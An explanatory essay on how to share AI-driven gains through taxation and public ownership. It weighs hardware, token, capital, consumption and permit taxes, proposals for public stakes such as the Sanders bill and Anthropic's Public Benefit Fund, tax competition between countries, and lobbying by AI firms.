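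If most income goes to capital, taxing capital is the obvious way to fund policies that spread the gains. Growiec and colleagues distinguish AI software from the hardware that runs it, such as chips and robots. Once machines can do all essential work, hardware becomes the scarce input because software is easy to copy. Hardware's share of income then rises toward 100%, while software's falls toward zero. They conclude that a tax on hardware would keep reducing inequality, but that a "token tax" on the use of AI models would eventually raise almost nothing.

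This conclusion is less certain if a few developers keep lasting rents, because the survey's framework leaves out market power. In the near term, a token tax could raise the price of AI as a monopolist does, but for the public's benefit. In the wage example, a tax that raised the price from 0.25 to 0.35 would lift substitutable workers' wages to the monopoly level and bring in the same 0.12 that the monopolist earned. It would also reduce output from 1.25 to 1.19, a larger loss than a tax on complementary workers would cause in that model.

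Albrecht makes the main case against capital taxes, arguing that they discourage investment and so lower wages, as long as the economy still needs workers. Albrecht adds that the features of AI that make capital good at replacing labor also make capital taxes worse for workers.

The earlier example with an elasticity of 2 shows the size of the problem. Suppose equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers require a 3% return after tax. Without a tax, each worker has about 9.8 units of capital and earns 1.03. If the government taxes the return after depreciation at 25%, savers need a 4% return before tax to keep 3%.

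- Capital per worker falls to 7.7, and the wage falls by 0.09 to 0.94.
- The tax raises 0.08 per worker, so workers end up slightly poorer even if they receive all of it.
- The owners' income after tax falls from 0.29 to 0.23.

Inequality falls, but nobody is better off. The same tax would lower wages by only about 2% if the elasticity were 0.5, compared with 8% here, which supports Albrecht's point.

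The result depends on savers refusing any return below 3%. If they accept a little less, capital shrinks less and owners bear more of the tax. The result also changes if returns stay high no matter how much capital there is, as Trammell and Patel expect under full automation. If equipment in the same example lost only 12% of its value a year, the return after depreciation would never fall below 13%. A 50% tax would leave owners at least 6.5%, so they would keep adding capital and the revenue would keep growing. Capital taxes therefore look much better in a fully automated economy than in today's.

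### Other things to tax

A consumption tax avoids some of this damage. If the rate stays constant, it takes the same percentage whether people spend their money now or save it for later, so it doesn't discourage saving. Growiec and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favor such taxes while the labor share is falling.

Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they earn, but returning the revenue in equal payments can more than make up for this. Suppose one household spends $40,000 a year and another spends $400,000. A 20% tax takes $8,000 from the first and $80,000 from the second, and an equal split of the revenue gives each $44,000. The tax would fail to spread the gains if AI companies used most of the economy's output to build more machines, because little of that output would reach consumers.

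Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. Energy use is easy to measure with existing meters. But less than 5% of income comes from natural resources, so taxes on land and energy would raise too little on their own unless that share grew.

Larsen and colleagues (2026) propose selling permits to build robots and computing capacity, with a cap on the total, and paying out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues see this as a mixture of a capital tax and a basic income. Companies would find the permits harder to evade than an ordinary tax because they would have to pay before they build. But a cap would make computing scarcer, which could enrich the owners of existing chips unless they had to buy permits too.

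### Giving the public a share of the capital

Universal basic capital gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. Payments grow automatically with that income, and the policy changes who owns capital instead of only taxing the owners. Growiec and colleagues think that this policy and a basic income funded by capital taxes are the most likely to produce a lasting reduction in inequality. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership could become concentrated again.

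The 100-person economy from the start shows how large such a stake would have to be. After automation, capital earns 80 of the 100 units of income, and ten people own 90% of the capital. The table shows what happens if a public fund takes part of everyone's capital and divides the returns equally among all 100 people.

| Public fund's stake in all capital | Income of the top ten | Gini coefficient |
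|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 71 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 42 | 0.32 |

A 50% stake would bring the top ten's income back to its level before automation, however many firms there were, while a 5% stake would barely change their income.

Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill in June 2026 that would give a federal fund half of each of the largest AI companies. According to Roll Call, companies with AI sales above $200 million a year would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. The government could spend 5% of the shares' average value each year on payments to the public and on services such as education and housing. The bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

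Sanders estimated the first payments at about $1,000 per person a year. Paying that to 340 million Americans would take $340 billion a year, so the fund would need shares worth $6.8 trillion. Half of Anthropic at a $1.5 trillion valuation and half of OpenAI at its hoped-for $1.25 trillion valuation would together be worth about $1.4 trillion, enough to pay roughly $200 per person. The rest would have to come from the AI businesses of companies such as Google and Nvidia. The fund also couldn't sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends from an industry where many firms still lose money.

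Public ownership could also weaken competition. A fund with half the votes in every developer would be the largest common owner in the industry, and a price war would reduce its income. Sanders wants those votes because they would let the public block harmful uses of AI. Non-voting shares would keep the fund out of pricing decisions, but the public would not get that control.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain a reason to keep the companies from failing. The bill bans using the fund for bailouts, though a later Congress could find other money. A government also has a conflict of interest when it both regulates a company and profits from it. Abdullahi (2026) raises this concern about OpenAI's reported talks with Washington in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

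Support for some public stake in AI companies crosses party lines. President Trump said in June that the American public could become "a partner" in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that the public should own shares in AI companies but rejected the 50% stake Sanders wants (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

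### What have the companies promised?

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a voluntary but binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any profits that became extremely large relative to the world economy. Such a promise costs a company little when it signs, because few companies ever become that profitable. But the clause would not spread moderate profits. If the threshold were 1% of world output, for example, even the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would be only about a tenth of it.

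Anthropic made a more immediate promise in October 2026, when it committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). At the offer price, that stake is worth between $55 billion and $75 billion, depending on which shares one counts. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the last, tenfold growth would allow five additions, and the fund's stake could reach 15%.

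The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) explain in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that this structure allows payments to individuals, which a charity generally couldn't make. Unlike a private foundation, the fund doesn't have to spend at least 5% of its assets each year, and it can disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor they interviewed, said the pledge "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Until the fund gives something away, Anthropic's managers decide where the money goes.

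Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion at the offer price. Including other commitments, Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will serve the public good. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard also cites a rough estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. That is about $110 a year per American, or less than $5 per person worldwide.

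OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which controls the company, has committed $1 billion to build up its grantmaking. In April, OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in companies across the AI economy and pay returns directly to citizens, but the fund would need government action.

### Why rivals find it costly to give more

A developer that gives away cash has less to spend on staying at the frontier. Suppose two rivals each take in $100 and have $15 left after their costs. If one donates a tenth of its revenue, it has $5 left for expansion while its rival has $15. If it raises its prices to compensate, customers may leave. When both give the same amount, neither falls behind, so a tax on all developers can raise more than any one of them would volunteer.

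Giving shares is easier than giving cash because it takes no money out of research, which may be why Anthropic's largest pledges consist of shares. But it dilutes the other owners and leaves the company with less stock to offer employees and investors.

Rivalry can also encourage giving if companies compete for public approval. In June, OpenAI was considering donating shares to a public fund while Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic announced its own fund four months later, and Elon Musk pledged to donate some SpaceX shares the next day. The timing is only suggestive, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and had other reasons to seek goodwill. Companies competing for approval may also benefit more from announcing donations than from making them.

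### Why one country can't tax freely

Governments can also undercut one another, because capital can move abroad far more easily than workers can. Suppose a country taxes $100 billion of AI profits at 30% and collects $30 billion. If a neighbor then offers a 10% rate and half the profits move there, revenue falls to $15 billion. Cutting the rate to 20% would bring in $20 billion if all the profits stayed. But the neighbor can then cut its rate further, so both countries may end up collecting less than if they had agreed on a common rate.

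Competition between developers makes it harder for them to resist moving data centers to avoid a local tax on computing. A monopolist can pay the tax out of its monopoly profits, but a developer with thin margins may have to move if its competitors already run their data centers somewhere cheaper.

A tax based on a company's sales within a country is harder to escape. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Garman (2025) to set companies' contributions to a public capital fund this way. A company that sells $10 billion of AI services in France would owe the same amount wherever it keeps its servers or headquarters. Countries without their own developers could also use this method, although a supplier might pass part of the cost on to local customers or leave a small market. Sanders's bill includes rules against moving offshore, which are easier to enforce on companies that need American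 customers. Taxing capital income worldwide would still require international agreement.

### Do wealthy rivals check each other's political influence?

Several developers may lobby less than one would if each hopes the others will pay. Suppose a new tax would cost the industry $100 million and a $30 million campaign would defeat it. A monopolist would fund the campaign. Five equal firms would each save only $20 million, so none would fund it alone. But five firms can easily agree to pay $6 million each, so competition among a few firms does little to prevent lobbying that benefits them all.

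AI firms are more likely to oppose each other when a policy helps some and hurts others. A rule on access to cloud computing, for example, would help developers that rent chips and hurt the companies that own them. Growiec and colleagues point to basic income as an issue on which owners would probably unite, because all of them would gain if it grew more slowly than the returns on capital.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed and mostly anecdotal. OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to public ownership, which gave lawmakers more than one proposal to consider. But in June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft "set aside their rivalry" to warn Congress about AI and biological weapons, according to a Fortune headline that ran beside *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That warning was about safety, not taxes, but it shows that competition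 doesn't prevent firms from acting together.

Sanders told reporters that the companies are harder to negotiate with because they can spend money against their opponents in elections. Cappelletti and Kim report that Sanders also raised the industry's growing election spending with Altman, who did not commit to limiting it. Anthropic has said that its Public Benefit Fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving, but this doesn't restrict political spending by the company itself or by its wealthy shareholders.
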